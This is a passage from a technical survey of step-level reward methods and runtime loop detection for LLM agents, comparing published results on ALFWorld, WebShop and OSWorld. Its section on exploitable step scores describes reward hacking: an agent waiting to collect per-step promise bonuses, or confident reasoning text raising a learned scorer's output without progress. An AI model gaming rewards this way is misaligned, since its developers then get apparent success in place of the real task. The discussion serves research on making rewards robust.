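GiGPO groups steps by the environment's state, not by what the agent has seen, and a look doesn't change the kitchen. If the state is the kitchen alone, every look in all four runs goes into one group, whatever the agent knew at the time. Run A's first look into cupboard 1 and run B's fourth look into the same cupboard then both have a return of 0.951, so they get the same step advantage, although only one was informative.

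Including the latest observation in the state helps only a little. It would put A's look into cupboard 3 in the same group as B's returns to cupboard 1, which is a useful comparison, but it would also group A's first look into cupboard 2 with B's repeated looks into it.

The opposite problem arises in complicated environments, where two runs may never reach exactly the same state. Most groups then have only one member, and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones.

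*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead groups steps by the agent's belief. Before each action, the agent writes down which facts on a fixed list it believes are true, and the software compares steps where it wrote down the same facts. In the kitchen, this could reproduce the grouping in the table above. The method also rewards beliefs that later observations confirm. If the agent can't check a belief until several steps later, the reward goes to the step where it formed the belief.

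With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method solved 93.2 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 75.1 percent of WebShop tasks, about 7 percentage points more than GiGPO on each. The method changes both the grouping and the reward, so the gain can't be attributed to the grouping alone. It would also put an agent in the wrong group if the agent forgot to record an empty cupboard.

Even perfect grouping doesn't remove the noise in each return. *AdaStep*, by Wang and colleagues, gives an example from WebShop, where the agent had to buy three-meat-flavoured snacks. Two runs made the same correct click on the flavour. One then finished in 8 steps, while the other browsed more pages and finished in 23. GiGPO gave the click an advantage of +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run, penalising it for the unnecessary browsing that came later.

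In a household task that required a cooled pot, the agent washed the pot, which did nothing to cool it. That step received a score of +4.13 in the one run that later succeeded.

*AdaStep* multiplies each group's step advantages by a weight. The weight estimates how much of the variation in returns comes from the choice of action rather than from what happened afterwards. Weighting changes the two scores for the correct click to +1.07 and +0.35. Washing the pot still gets +0.86 in the successful run, so the weighting reduces the error without removing it. The method beat GiGPO by up to 9.36 points.

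### Judging steps once the outcome is known

Another source of step scores is hindsight. After a successful run, the software can tell the model how the task ended and ask how likely each action looks now. Tan and colleagues use this in their method, HCAPO. In the theory behind it, a step's credit is its discounted return multiplied by the ratio

ρ = (probability of the action given the outcome) / (probability of the action without it).

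Suppose an agent in the kitchen has a 0.25 probability of looking in cupboard 3 before it knows where the mug is, and a 0.90 probability afterwards. The ratio is 3.6, so looking there gets extra credit. Walking to the table with the mug in hand might have a probability of 0.95 in both cases, which gives a ratio of 1.

HCAPO divides each action's hindsight score by the average hindsight score in the same run, instead of calculating the bottom half of this ratio. This takes little compute, but it changes what the number means. If the run had only these two steps, the average would be 0.925. The look into cupboard 3 would get 0.97 and the walk 1.03, so the obvious step would get more credit than the discovery. A score like this can easily end up measuring how predictable an action is.

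In hindsight, A's first look into cupboard 1 also seems as unnecessary as B's fourth. In a failed run the discounted return is zero, so the ratio has no effect and C's useful looks get the same credit as its repeats.

HCAPO adds the hindsight score to the GRPO advantage, but sets that score to zero wherever it would be negative in a successful run. Tan and colleagues call this a "do-no-harm" mask. It protects steps like A's first two looks, but it also leaves B's six repeats with their full +1. Training can still make the repeats rarer, because it reinforces useful actions more, and raising their probability lowers that of the alternatives. That may be how HCAPO shortened WebShop runs. The discount factor may also have contributed, since it favours short runs regardless of the hindsight score.

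With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO solved 73.8 percent of WebShop tasks and 91.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks, about the same as GiGPO. Smoothing the scores over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9 percent. This improvement suggests that finding the exact step mattered less than the theory implies.

### Learned scores for promise and progress

A developer can also train a second model to score steps. For mathematics, such models usually judge whether a line of reasoning is correct, but correctness is a poor measure of an agent's actions. For example, opening a login page takes an agent away from the page where it has to post a comment, yet it can't post without logging in. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scores *promise*, the chance of eventual success after an action, and *progress*, the change in promise since the previous step.

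Their scorer outputs one number per step, *M*ₜ, as its estimate of the promise *Q*ₜ. Its training loss adds two errors:

½(*M*ₜ − *Q*ₜ)² + β[(*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁) − (*Q*ₜ − *Q*ₜ₋₁)]²

The second part of the loss matters for loops. Suppose an agent repeats a call and its true promise stays at 0.50. A scorer that outputs 0.55 and then 0.45 is off by 0.05 each time, and so is one that outputs 0.55 twice, so the first part of the loss is the same for both. The second part penalises only the first scorer, because its score fell when the true promise had not changed.

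The training labels can also affect whether the scorer penalizes useless repeats. A common older method continues the run several times after each action and labels the action 1 if any continuation succeeds, so a useless repeat gets a 1 whenever the agent can still recover. Xi and colleagues instead build the labels from the scorer's own estimates at later steps, which also takes far fewer runs.

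The scorer was tested mainly as a guide for choosing actions while the agent works. At each step, the agent proposes several actions for each of several partial runs, and the software keeps the highest-scoring ones. In the largest setting, with a 3-billion-parameter model, this gave 76.0 on WebShop, compared with 54.5 for a scorer trained on promise alone and 57.0 for one trained on final outcomes. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 56.7, 44.3 and 43.3, in the same order. On BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, the progress term added less than a point over promise alone.

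None of these figures is a count of repeated actions. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) examines which steps a learned scorer rates highly in ALFWorld tasks where all eight runs failed. Neither GRPO nor GiGPO learns anything from the outcome in such groups. The scorer gave more than 0.8 to steps that reached the location of a needed object, and less than 0.15 to actions that the environment answered with "Nothing happens". In one failed search for a vase, every return to a place scored lower than the first visit.

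Across nine such groups, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in 21 percent of all steps, but in 93 percent of the steps in the top tenth by credit. So the scorer could pick out useful steps in a run like C, which the methods based on final results couldn't do. ALFWorld makes this fairly easy, though, because its text often shows that an action did nothing.

### Fixed rules for good and bad steps

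Some developers score steps with written rules instead of a learned scorer. *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to tag its steps with labels such as planning, exploration and reflection. A program then rewards tagged steps that help solve the task, and training combines these rewards with one for the final outcome. In tests on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.6 percent on the hardest split of unseen tasks. *RLVMR* also reports significantly fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors.

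A rule that scores individual steps can give credit even in a failed run. If a look tagged "exploration" earned a reward only when it opened a new cupboard, run C would get credit for cupboard 4 and nothing for its 17 repeats. The rule has to check that the cupboard is new, because if the tag alone earned the reward, an agent could tag every repeat as "exploration".

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that needs no tags. The software keeps a list of all the observations in a run. If a step returns an observation already on the list, the agent receives a penalty of one fortieth of the reward for success. It gets nothing extra for new observations, so it can't gain from novelty alone.

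The rule covers two kinds of failure. In an *action loop*, the agent goes back and forth between places such as the fridge and the microwave and keeps seeing the same things. An *invalid action* is one the environment can't carry out, such as taking an object that isn't there. ALFWorld returns the same message for most of these, so after the first one in a run, every further invalid action produces a duplicate, even if the agent tries a different action each time.

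In the kitchen example, run B would lose 0.15 and run C 0.425, while A and D would lose nothing. Unlike a flat per-step penalty, this one does not penalize genuine search. Dupty and colleagues train with PPO, which can assign the penalty to particular steps.

To test the penalty, they trained two 1.5-billion-parameter agents that differed only in whether they received it. After 100 training steps, they ran each on the same 128 ALFWorld tasks in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones. These are the results in familiar scenes:

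| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that returned a duplicate observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| Runs in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per run | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Invalid actions followed by a valid one | 47.2% | 59.9% |

Results were similar in new scenes. This comparison is the best evidence here that a step-level reward reduces wasted steps, because the training differed only in that reward. The agent with the penalty also succeeded more often, and its exploration broadened before its success rate rose.

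After 300 training steps, Dupty and colleagues' full method solved 94.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks. Its agent repeated an earlier action or observation in 11.53 percent of steps, compared with 45.31 percent for an agent they trained with GiGPO. The higher figure is compatible with GiGPO's own tidy group sizes late in training, because those sizes count each state once, so a handful of states that a stuck agent visits dozens of times would hardly show.

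The results on WebShop look different. The full method solved 78.3 percent of tasks, compared with the published 65.0 percent for GiGPO, but its repetition rate was 40.83 percent, compared with 43.25. Such a small difference in repetition probably doesn't explain a gain of 13 points. The two methods also use different training algorithms, which may account for some of the gain.

The rule suits a house where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Elsewhere, it would wrongly penalise useful repeats such as status checks and test reruns. It also doesn't guarantee progress. In its failed runs, the agent with the penalty kept finding new observations until it ran out of steps, whereas the GiGPO agent mostly repeated observations.

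### Step scores that an agent can exploit

Every step score gives an agent another way to earn reward without finishing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates step scores (process rewards) as harder to hack than outcome rewards, and cites the proof that potential-based bonuses do not change which policy is best. But *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* lists reward hacking among the weaknesses of process supervision.

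The proof covers only bonuses that equal a change in potential, and many step scores don't have that form. Suppose an agent stands at the table with the mug, and its promise is 0.95. If training adds the promise to the reward at each step, the agent can wait for ten steps and collect 9.5 before it delivers the mug. Waiting earns nothing if training instead adds *progress*, the change in promise from one step to the next. Progress is a change in potential, so the proof applies as long as the scorer always gives the same state the same score.

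A learned scorer may not do that. Its input is text that grows with every step. If that text includes the agent's reasoning, a confident sentence might raise the score without any change in the kitchen. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* alternates between training the agent and training the scorer on preferences between whole runs. This should help the scorer adapt when the agent finds new ways to raise its score, but a preference for successful runs still doesn't identify which of their steps were wasted.

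A penalty for duplicate observations is harder to game, since the agent can't edit what the environment returns. Dupty and colleagues argue that the agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state. That holds for ALFWorld's fixed messages, but a search engine may return the same results in a different order when the query changes slightly, and exact matching would treat the page as new.

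### Do the scores find the steps that matter?

A rise in success doesn't prove that the step scores were right. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) checked several such scores by replaying ALFWorld runs. The software returned to a decision, tried other actions the agent might have chosen, and ran each one forward many times. The decision mattered if the choice of action changed the success rate.

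The first version of the paper, from August 2026, tested whether a judge model's scores, hindsight ratios or the agent's own confidence in each action could identify the important decisions. None did better than chance. Only 30.5 percent of the testable decisions had a measurable effect. The hindsight scores mostly tracked the agent's confidence, with a median rank correlation of 0.75, and telling the model the outcome added essentially nothing. This fits the weakness in HCAPO's shortcut, though the audit used an adapted version of the method.

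A later version of the paper is more cautious. Zhang ran two independent sets of replays at 172 decisions, with 16 continuations for each action. The estimated effects from the two sets had a correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of only 0.330. Because the two sets ranked the effects differently, a score that disagrees with either ranking isn't necessarily bad. The revised paper finds a modest positive link for the judge's scores.

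The later version also went back to 30 failed runs and changed an action at a step picked by the confidence or hindsight score. This raised success by 8.54 points compared with rerunning the original action at the same step. Most of that gain came from simply trying a different action. Picking the step by score beat picking it at random by 3.33 points, which is too uncertain to count as a real difference.

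The training results were also inconclusive. In the first version, none of seven training set-ups reliably beat the untrained agent. In a later pilot, Zhang trained one agent with hindsight scores and another with the same scores calculated without knowledge of the outcome. The agent trained with hindsight scores was 1.56 points ahead after three updates and 1.56 points behind after six. Only 7 of its 96 groups contained both successes and failures, so the scores had little chance to make a difference.

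These results are a good reason to doubt that hindsight scores work by finding the decisive steps. They are much weaker evidence about wasted steps, because the audit measures a step's effect on success. A step can have no measurable effect because it was useless, or because the agent's other options were equally good. A's first look into cupboard 1 and B's fourth may both have no effect on success, even though only B's is a repeat. A judge model could do badly at finding turning points and still recognise a duplicate call.

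There are also too few replays to measure how much one repeat lowers the chance of success. When about half the continuations succeed, the difference in success rate between two sets of 16 has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, while an early wasted look in the kitchen lowers the success rate by only 0.3 points.

Finally, the audit can test a decision only if the agent would sometimes choose differently. In the first version, one model produced no alternative at 13.1 percent of decisions and another at 26.8 percent. An agent deep in a loop may put nearly all its probability on repeating itself again, so the audit could have to leave out the worst loops.

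## Detecting and interrupting loops while the agent runs

The software that executes an agent's tool calls handles every call and result, so it can detect a loop in progress and respond to it without any change to the model. Simple rules detect loops fairly well, but several of the obvious responses barely change how many tasks the agent solves.

### Building a detector

A detector first converts each call to a standard form so that it can ignore differences in formatting. Standardising seems to make little difference in practice. When Chen and colleagues collected loops from Qwen3-8B's runs on CodeGym, they got 9,403 usable examples with standardised calls and 9,294 with a plain text comparison. Standardising too much causes false alarms. For example, if the detector drops the page-number argument, a request for page 2 of the search results looks like a repeat of the request for page 1.

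Next, the software joins the call to its result and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text and almost certainly different for any other text. The software can then quickly compare a new step with hundreds of earlier ones. But if the result includes a timestamp, a repeated step can have a different hash each time, and the software will miss the loop.

Another drawback of a hash that includes the result is that it can't be computed until the call has run. To stop a call beforehand, the software must match on information it already has. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, match on the proposed action together with the visible state, such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and the facts it has confirmed.

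The detector then counts matches. The comparison below shows when four counting rules would fire in the kitchen example and in a case where an agent keeps checking a job's status and getting "still running".

| Rule | Run B (cupboards 1, 2, 1, 2, …) | Run C (cupboards 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, …) | Status check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call and result four times in a row | Never | Never | 4th check |
| Third match among the latest six actions | 5th look | Never | 3rd check |
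| Pattern of two to four actions, twice in a row | 4th look | 6th look | 4th check |
| Third match anywhere in the run | 5th look | 7th look | 3rd check |

OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses the rule in the top row, according to Chen and colleagues. The rule catches an agent that keeps requesting the same broken link, but it misses both kitchen loops because the agent never looks in the same cupboard twice in a row. A short window also misses run C, where the agent returns to each cupboard only on every third look.

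The pattern rule catches both runs early, but it would miss an agent that circled five cupboards. Counting how often each step occurs over the whole run can detect cycles of any length, but it can be slow. In a cycle of *L* steps, the *r*th occurrence of a step comes (*r* − 1)*L* steps after the first. With an eight-step cycle and a threshold of four occurrences, the count reaches the threshold 24 steps after the first occurrence, which is more than the kitchen task's whole step budget.

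None of the rules fires on run A, which is right, or on run D, which fails without repeating anything. They all fire on the status check, which may be sensible.

### Rules for clicks and screens

On a screen, exact matching can be too strict, because an agent that misses a button may click slightly to one side the next time. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, wrote looser rules for agents that operate a desktop computer. The software compares each proposed action with the last five and flags it in any of these cases:

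- At least two of them are the same type of action, aimed within 80 coordinate units of the same point.
- The agent proposes to scroll or wait, and has already done so at least twice.
- The agent proposes to type text or press keys that it has already entered at least twice.
- The model's last two responses are identical, and the type of action has already occurred.
- The latest actions form a pattern of two to four actions that repeats. For this rule, the software looks back over eight actions.

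Lee and Choi varied the settings with Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. The agent solved 32.8 percent of tasks without any loop control and 34.8 percent when the software waited for three matching actions before interrupting. Waiting for four or five made practically no difference, but waiting for only two lowered the figure to 33.0 percent, probably because the software was interrupting legitimate repetition. When clicks had to hit exactly the same point to count as matching, the agent solved 36.9 percent, so there is no sign that the looser region matching helped. However, the differences between settings are little larger than the variation between trials.

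Yu and colleagues also compared how many attempts to allow before intercepting a repeated action, using 20 tasks in each of three text environments. Intercepting the second or third attempt gave the same success rates, but waiting until the fourth lowered them in all three environments. Intercepting the third attempt looks like a reasonable default, although 60 tasks are too few to be sure.

### Matching by meaning

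Exact matching treats a search for "mug" and a search for "a mug" as different. The software can instead use a model to convert each step into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then treats two steps as the same if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold.

Comparing embeddings would catch the reworded search. But suppose a status check returns "12 percent complete" and then "13 percent complete". Exact matching correctly counts the second answer as new, but the two texts may be so similar that an embedding comparison reports a loop. Searches for flights on 3 May and 5 May pose the same problem, because changing one digit makes it a different search. Raising the similarity threshold avoids some of these false alarms but misses more reworded searches.

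Chen and colleagues didn't test embeddings, but they found that near-duplicates, such as slightly reworded searches, made up 46.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's actions when it had its full history, compared with 6.6 percent for exact repeats. A detector that responded to every near-duplicate would interrupt the agent at nearly half of its steps, even though these calls were more common in the tasks it solved.

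Switching from one argument to another and back within three calls was a stronger warning sign than exact repeats. The odds of failure in tasks with this pattern were 3.10 times the odds in other tasks, compared with 1.62 times for exact repeats. The pattern occurred in only 3.3 percent of tasks, so this estimate is rough, and a detector that looked only for it would miss most loops.

### Testing for progress

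Matching alone can't distinguish a loop from a sensible status check, so some detectors also test whether the agent is making progress. In CANDID, a match triggers a second check. The software gives the agent's own model the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed one, and prompts it to judge whether the agent is stuck. The prompt leaves out the reason for the flag to avoid biasing the answer. The software intervenes only if the model's response identifies a loop or recommends a change of strategy.

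This should avoid interrupting an agent that is scrolling through a long document. But Lee and Choi also argue that small models are poor judges of their own progress, and they don't report how often the confirmation was right. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the software started its loop response at 26.6 percent of all steps, which is a lot for a method meant to intervene sparingly.

Luo and colleagues measure progress from the record that their software keeps of the agent's beliefs and open items. Over a window of recent updates, their software computes

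*H* = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*).

Here *P* is the share of items open at the start of the window that have stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of updates without progress, and *R* measures how often the relevant part of the record returns to an earlier version. The software calculates *H* separately for things to learn and things to do, takes the lower value, and reports trapping when that value falls to a set threshold.

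Suppose an agent has one open question, where the mug is, and seven of its last eight updates bring no progress. If the record never returns to an earlier version, *P* is 1, *S* is 0.875 and *H* is 0.125. If the agent had started with two open questions and answered one of them, *P* would be 0.5 and *H* would rise to about 0.56. Unlike a hash, this measure can catch an agent that makes a different useless call every time. But it needs a model to keep an accurate record, and a mistaken record could hide a trap or indicate one that isn't there.

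### Step limits and code that lacks them

A hard step limit needs no loop detector. The main agent frameworks offer one. LangChain and CrewAI let developers cap iterations, the OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error after a maximum number of turns, and LangGraph has a recursion limit. Coding agents often combine a limit with other checks. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent with a loop detector and an iteration cap. After an error, OpenDev sends the model up to three recovery messages before ending the run.

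A generous step limit may barely reduce the success rate. In Lee and Choi's tests without loop control, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 35.3 percent of the OSWorld tasks with 50 steps and 35.4 percent with 100. A tight limit is riskier because it cuts off useful work along with the loops. In Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs with summaries, looping was severe at steps 16 to 20, yet 57 percent of those steps were not exact repeats.

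A limit stops a loop only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. Suppose an agent can take ten turns per attempt, but an outer program starts a new attempt whenever a checker rejects the answer. If the checker keeps rejecting answers, the program can run forever without any attempt exceeding ten turns.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool for finding such gaps before an agent runs (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"). The tool reads a project's Python code and translates the commands of eight frameworks into common elements, such as model calls, tool calls, growing message histories and limits. It connects these elements in a graph and searches for cycles, including ones that exist only because a framework sends a tool's result back to the model.

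IAL-Scan keeps a cycle if the agent can reach it and each round can make a costly call or add to stored data. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model might never produce that output. Finally, a language model helps remove doubtful cases, such as code used only for testing.

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, and the language model's filtering left 74. The researchers read the code for these and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects:

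| What could repeat without an effective limit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Rounds of tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 |
| Other calls to agents or evaluators | 5 |

LiteRAG, one of these projects, keeps asking a model for a plan until it can read the answer. It discards any reading errors and sets no limit on retries. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant from NVIDIA appends "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Each retry lengthens the conversation, so each call costs more than the last.

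Only 0.7 percent of the projects had a confirmed failure. The true share is probably higher, since a tool like this can miss cases. But the researchers confirmed the failures by inspecting code, so some of the loops may rarely occur in practice. The tool also treats a framework's default limit as sufficient, and it doesn't cover agents that waste steps within a limit. It would not flag run C, which stops at 20 steps after 17 pointless looks.

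### Stopping, warning and refusing

Chen and colleagues tried several responses to loops on the same 300 CodeGym tasks, using Qwen3-8B with summarised histories. They also tried two changes to how the software picks the model's words.

| Response | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 |
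| Remind the agent that it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 |
| Ask the agent to criticise its own behaviour | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 |
| Refuse exact duplicates | 46.7%, including refused calls | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Raise the temperature to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 16.99 |
| Penalise repeated words | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.85 |

Each response was tested only once on the 300 tasks, so differences of two or three points may be noise. Still, the agent both looped more and solved more tasks with the two changes in word choice, so a lower loop rate isn't a reliable sign of a better agent.

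*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies early exit for agents in simulated physical environments. Ending stuck runs saved about two steps per task but lowered success by 3.4 points, or roughly ten tasks. The number of successes lost to early exit depends on how often the agent would have recovered. Qwen3-8B succeeded in about 15 percent of its looping runs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 52 percent. Gemini looped in 34.3 percent of its runs with summaries, so ending every run at the first repeat would have lost about 18 successes per 100 tasks.

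Waiting for stronger evidence of a loop makes it safer to stop a run. Yu and colleagues studied Jev, a fast, cheap model that picks from a list of allowed actions without writing out any reasoning. On MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, Jev took the same action at least three times in the same visible state in 64 of 100 tasks. It solved only three of those 64, so ending them early would have prevented few successes.

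Lee and Choi found that warning Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B when it was stuck raised its overall success rate only from 35.3 to 37.0 percent. The warnings included what to avoid and what to try instead. After a warning, the agent still repeated the exact action 61.5 percent of the time, and 92.8 percent of the runs with a warning failed, though most of these tasks were probably hard anyway. In one case, the agent kept trying to turn on a switch, and the advice it wrote for itself just restated the same instruction. Lee and Choi note that written feedback works well with large proprietary models, so the result shouldn't be extended to those.

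A note can also discourage useful calls. Chen and colleagues examined 80 points where calling a tool again was reasonable because an earlier call had returned something different. Qwen3-8B made the call 51.7 percent of the time with the ordinary record of its earlier call, and 20.6 percent of the time with a note that described the call as planned but not yet run and stated what it would return. At points where the call was a loop, the agent repeated it more often with the note than with the ordinary record. Only the ordinary record helped the agent distinguish loops from useful retries.

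### What refusing duplicates leaves unsolved

A duplicate blocker refuses to run a call that the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. In Chen and colleagues' test, this lowered the share of runs containing a loop from 57.3 to 46.7 percent when refused calls were counted, and to 5.7 percent when they were not.

By that count, the blocker seems to eliminate nearly all repetition, but the agent still proposed a call it had already run in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without the blocker. The success rate barely changed, and the agent used slightly more tokens, 24,900 per task instead of 23,900, because it still wrote out every call that the blocker refused.

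The blocker returned the earlier result, which should have helped whenever context compression had removed an answer the agent needed. Success stayed the same, so many of the repeats probably happened because the agent didn't know what to do next, and blocking a call doesn't tell it what to do. Blocking can still be worthwhile when a duplicate call is expensive or would repeat an action such as sending an email.

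Blocking repeated calls by returning stored results is dangerous when the answers can change. An agent that polls a job would get the stored reply "still running" each time, even after the job had finished, so the blocker would keep the agent in a loop. Developers need to exempt such calls or let stored results expire.

Refusal works better when it forces a different action. Yu and colleagues tried this with Jev, which scores every allowed action. When Jev proposed an action it had already taken twice in the same state, the software chose the best-scoring alternative. Success on MapReader rose from 39 to 62 percent. Jev always has another allowed action available, while Qwen3-8B had to generate a new call itself, which may explain why blocking helped only Jev.

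Even so, Jev's actions beyond the two-repeat threshold fell from 5,462 to 42 across the 100 MapReader tasks, but it still failed 38 of them.

### Giving the agent another way forward

An agent stuck in a loop may still be able to produce a better action. For example, it might keep pressing Ctrl+V with an empty clipboard, although another sample from the same model would type the web address directly. After confirming a loop, CANDID therefore samples four possible actions from the agent's own model at a high temperature. It removes any that match the loop or declare the task finished, and the model chooses from the rest. If none remain, the agent takes the original action.

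The four samples all differed from one another in 47.7 percent of cases and were all identical in only 8.4 percent. But they were all the same type of action in 83.9 percent of cases, so most of the variety was in details such as where to click.

With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, CANDID raised success on OSWorld from 35.3 to 38.8 percent and took about 10 percent more time. That gain includes the effect of a separate check on whether the agent has finished. Qwen3-VL-8B used only the loop response and gained 2.0 points, so breaking loops this way seems to help a little. Sampling alternatives at every step cut the larger model's success to 23.5 percent, which is a good reason to intervene only when something calls for it.

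Yu and colleagues instead hand control to a stronger model. Their software, LoopRoute, lets Jev act until it proposes the same action for the third time in the same visible state. A large language model then chooses the next two actions before Jev takes over again. In one ALFWorld task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The large model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Without the large model, Jev used all 100 steps and failed.

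The table shows success rates, averaged over seven large models where one takes part. The third environment is a cooking game built with TextWorld.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with its best alternative after a loop | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with a large model for two actions after a loop | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
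| A large model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

On average, LoopRoute cost 31 to 71 percent less than using the large model throughout, depending on the environment. The timing of the large model's help also seems to matter. In a test on MapReader, LoopRoute succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when the software brought in the large model at random for about the same number of actions. The random version handed back control after one action instead of two, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

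The savings depend on a default model that can do most of a task without the large model. Laya, another fast model, solved no MapReader tasks alone and 88 percent with LoopRoute. But that took 1,763 requests to the large model, slightly more than the 1,740 the large model needed to play every game by itself.

LoopRoute also acts too late to prevent a single fatal mistake. GPT-6-Astra won all 100 cooking games on its own but only 83 when it stepped in after Jev's loops. In all 17 lost games, Jev had taken an action it couldn't undo, such as ruining a required ingredient. Preventing that requires a check before irreversible actions, whether or not the agent has repeated anything.

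Luo and colleagues' software responds differently to each type of trap. If the agent's beliefs are static, the software tells the agent to avoid the action that isn't working. If they cycle, it tells the agent to break one of the recurring moves, and if they drift, to return to the current open item. It also requires new evidence that can distinguish between the possible answers if the agent needs to learn something, or a relevant change in the environment if the agent needs to do something. The software lifts these constraints once *H* rises above the threshold.

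In the incident with the slow inventory service, for example, another search of the same logs would pass a duplicate blocker because it is a new call, but it wouldn't meet the requirement for evidence that distinguishes the possible causes. Luo and colleagues' full system beat the strongest alternative by relative margins of up to 22.7 percent on ALFWorld and 37.9 percent on RCA-100. Those gains also reflect the effects of the written beliefs and contradiction checks, so they don't measure how much the matched recovery contributes.

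## Training agents on shortened runs and on their own loops

Software that interrupts loops doesn't change the model that produces them, so it has to interrupt them again on every task. Training can change the model, and the loops can supply the training signal. One method ends a training run once the agent stops making progress. Another keeps the run and uses the repeated action as an example of what not to do.

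### Ending a run when progress stalls

Zou and colleagues developed the first method, T³, from their theory of belief trap regions, where an agent makes no progress on average. The name is short for "Truncating Belief-Trapped Trajectories". Nobody can observe the moment an agent enters such a region, so T³ looks for a stall instead. Let *H*ₜ be the set of answers that are still possible after step *t*, and let *d* measure how much this set shrinks in one step. T³ ends the run at step *t* if

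*d*(*H*ⱼ, *H*ⱼ₊₁) ≤ Δ_min for every step *j* from *t* − *k* to *t* − 1.

In words, the run ends after *k* steps in a row that each shrink the set by no more than Δ_min. The exact rule depends on the task:

- In number guessing, the run ends as soon as the agent guesses a number that earlier answers have ruled out.
- In circuit decoding, the agent feeds 0s and 1s into hidden circuits to find out which circuits from a list they are. The run ends after three turns that eliminate no candidate.
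- In situation puzzles, the agent has to explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions of a model that knows the solution. The run ends after five replies of "Unknown" in a row.
- In the film tasks, the agent estimates a user's preferences. The run ends when the estimate has moved away from the true preferences twice in a row.

The number-guessing rule is stricter than the general condition. In the earlier example, T³ would end the run at 451, even though 451 was a better guess than any number still possible.

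In the kitchen example, suppose T³ allows three uninformative looks in a row, and any run it cuts short scores 0. Run A is unaffected. Run B now ends after 5 looks, before it reaches cupboard 3, and run C ends after 6 instead of 20. The four rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives every step in run A an advantage of +1.73 and every step in the other runs −0.58. Training now discourages B's return to cupboard 1, which it used to reinforce as much as finding the mug. It still discourages the sensible look into cupboard 4.

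A larger *k* makes it less likely that T³ will end a run that is still going well. Zou and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. Outside a trap, every step makes progress of at least ρ, and the measurement of progress has a bias of at most *M* plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The chance of wrongly ending the run over *k* such steps is then at most δ if

*k*(ρ − *M* − Δ_min)² ≥ 2σ² log(1/δ),

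provided that Δ_min is less than ρ − *M*. With ρ = 1, *M* = 0.2, Δ_min = 0 and σ = 0.5, three steps are enough to keep that chance below 5 percent. Real errors may not be independent, though. A judge that misunderstands one line of questioning could easily reply "Unknown" five times in a row.

### What T³ achieved

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, GRPO and GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits how far each update can change the probability of a whole response. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with T³. For situation puzzles, the score measures how many words the agent's explanation shares with the true one.

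| Task | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit decoding | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Number guessing | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Situation puzzles | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| Film preferences | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Film recommendation | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

T³ produced its largest gains where ordinary training had gone badly. On number guessing, it raised GRPO's score by 30.1 points, but this only brought GRPO level with PPO without T³. On film recommendation, the agent scored 27.7 before training and lower after training with any of the three ordinary methods. Where ordinary training had worked well, T³ usually added less than 4 points. So T³ may be most useful as protection against unstable training.

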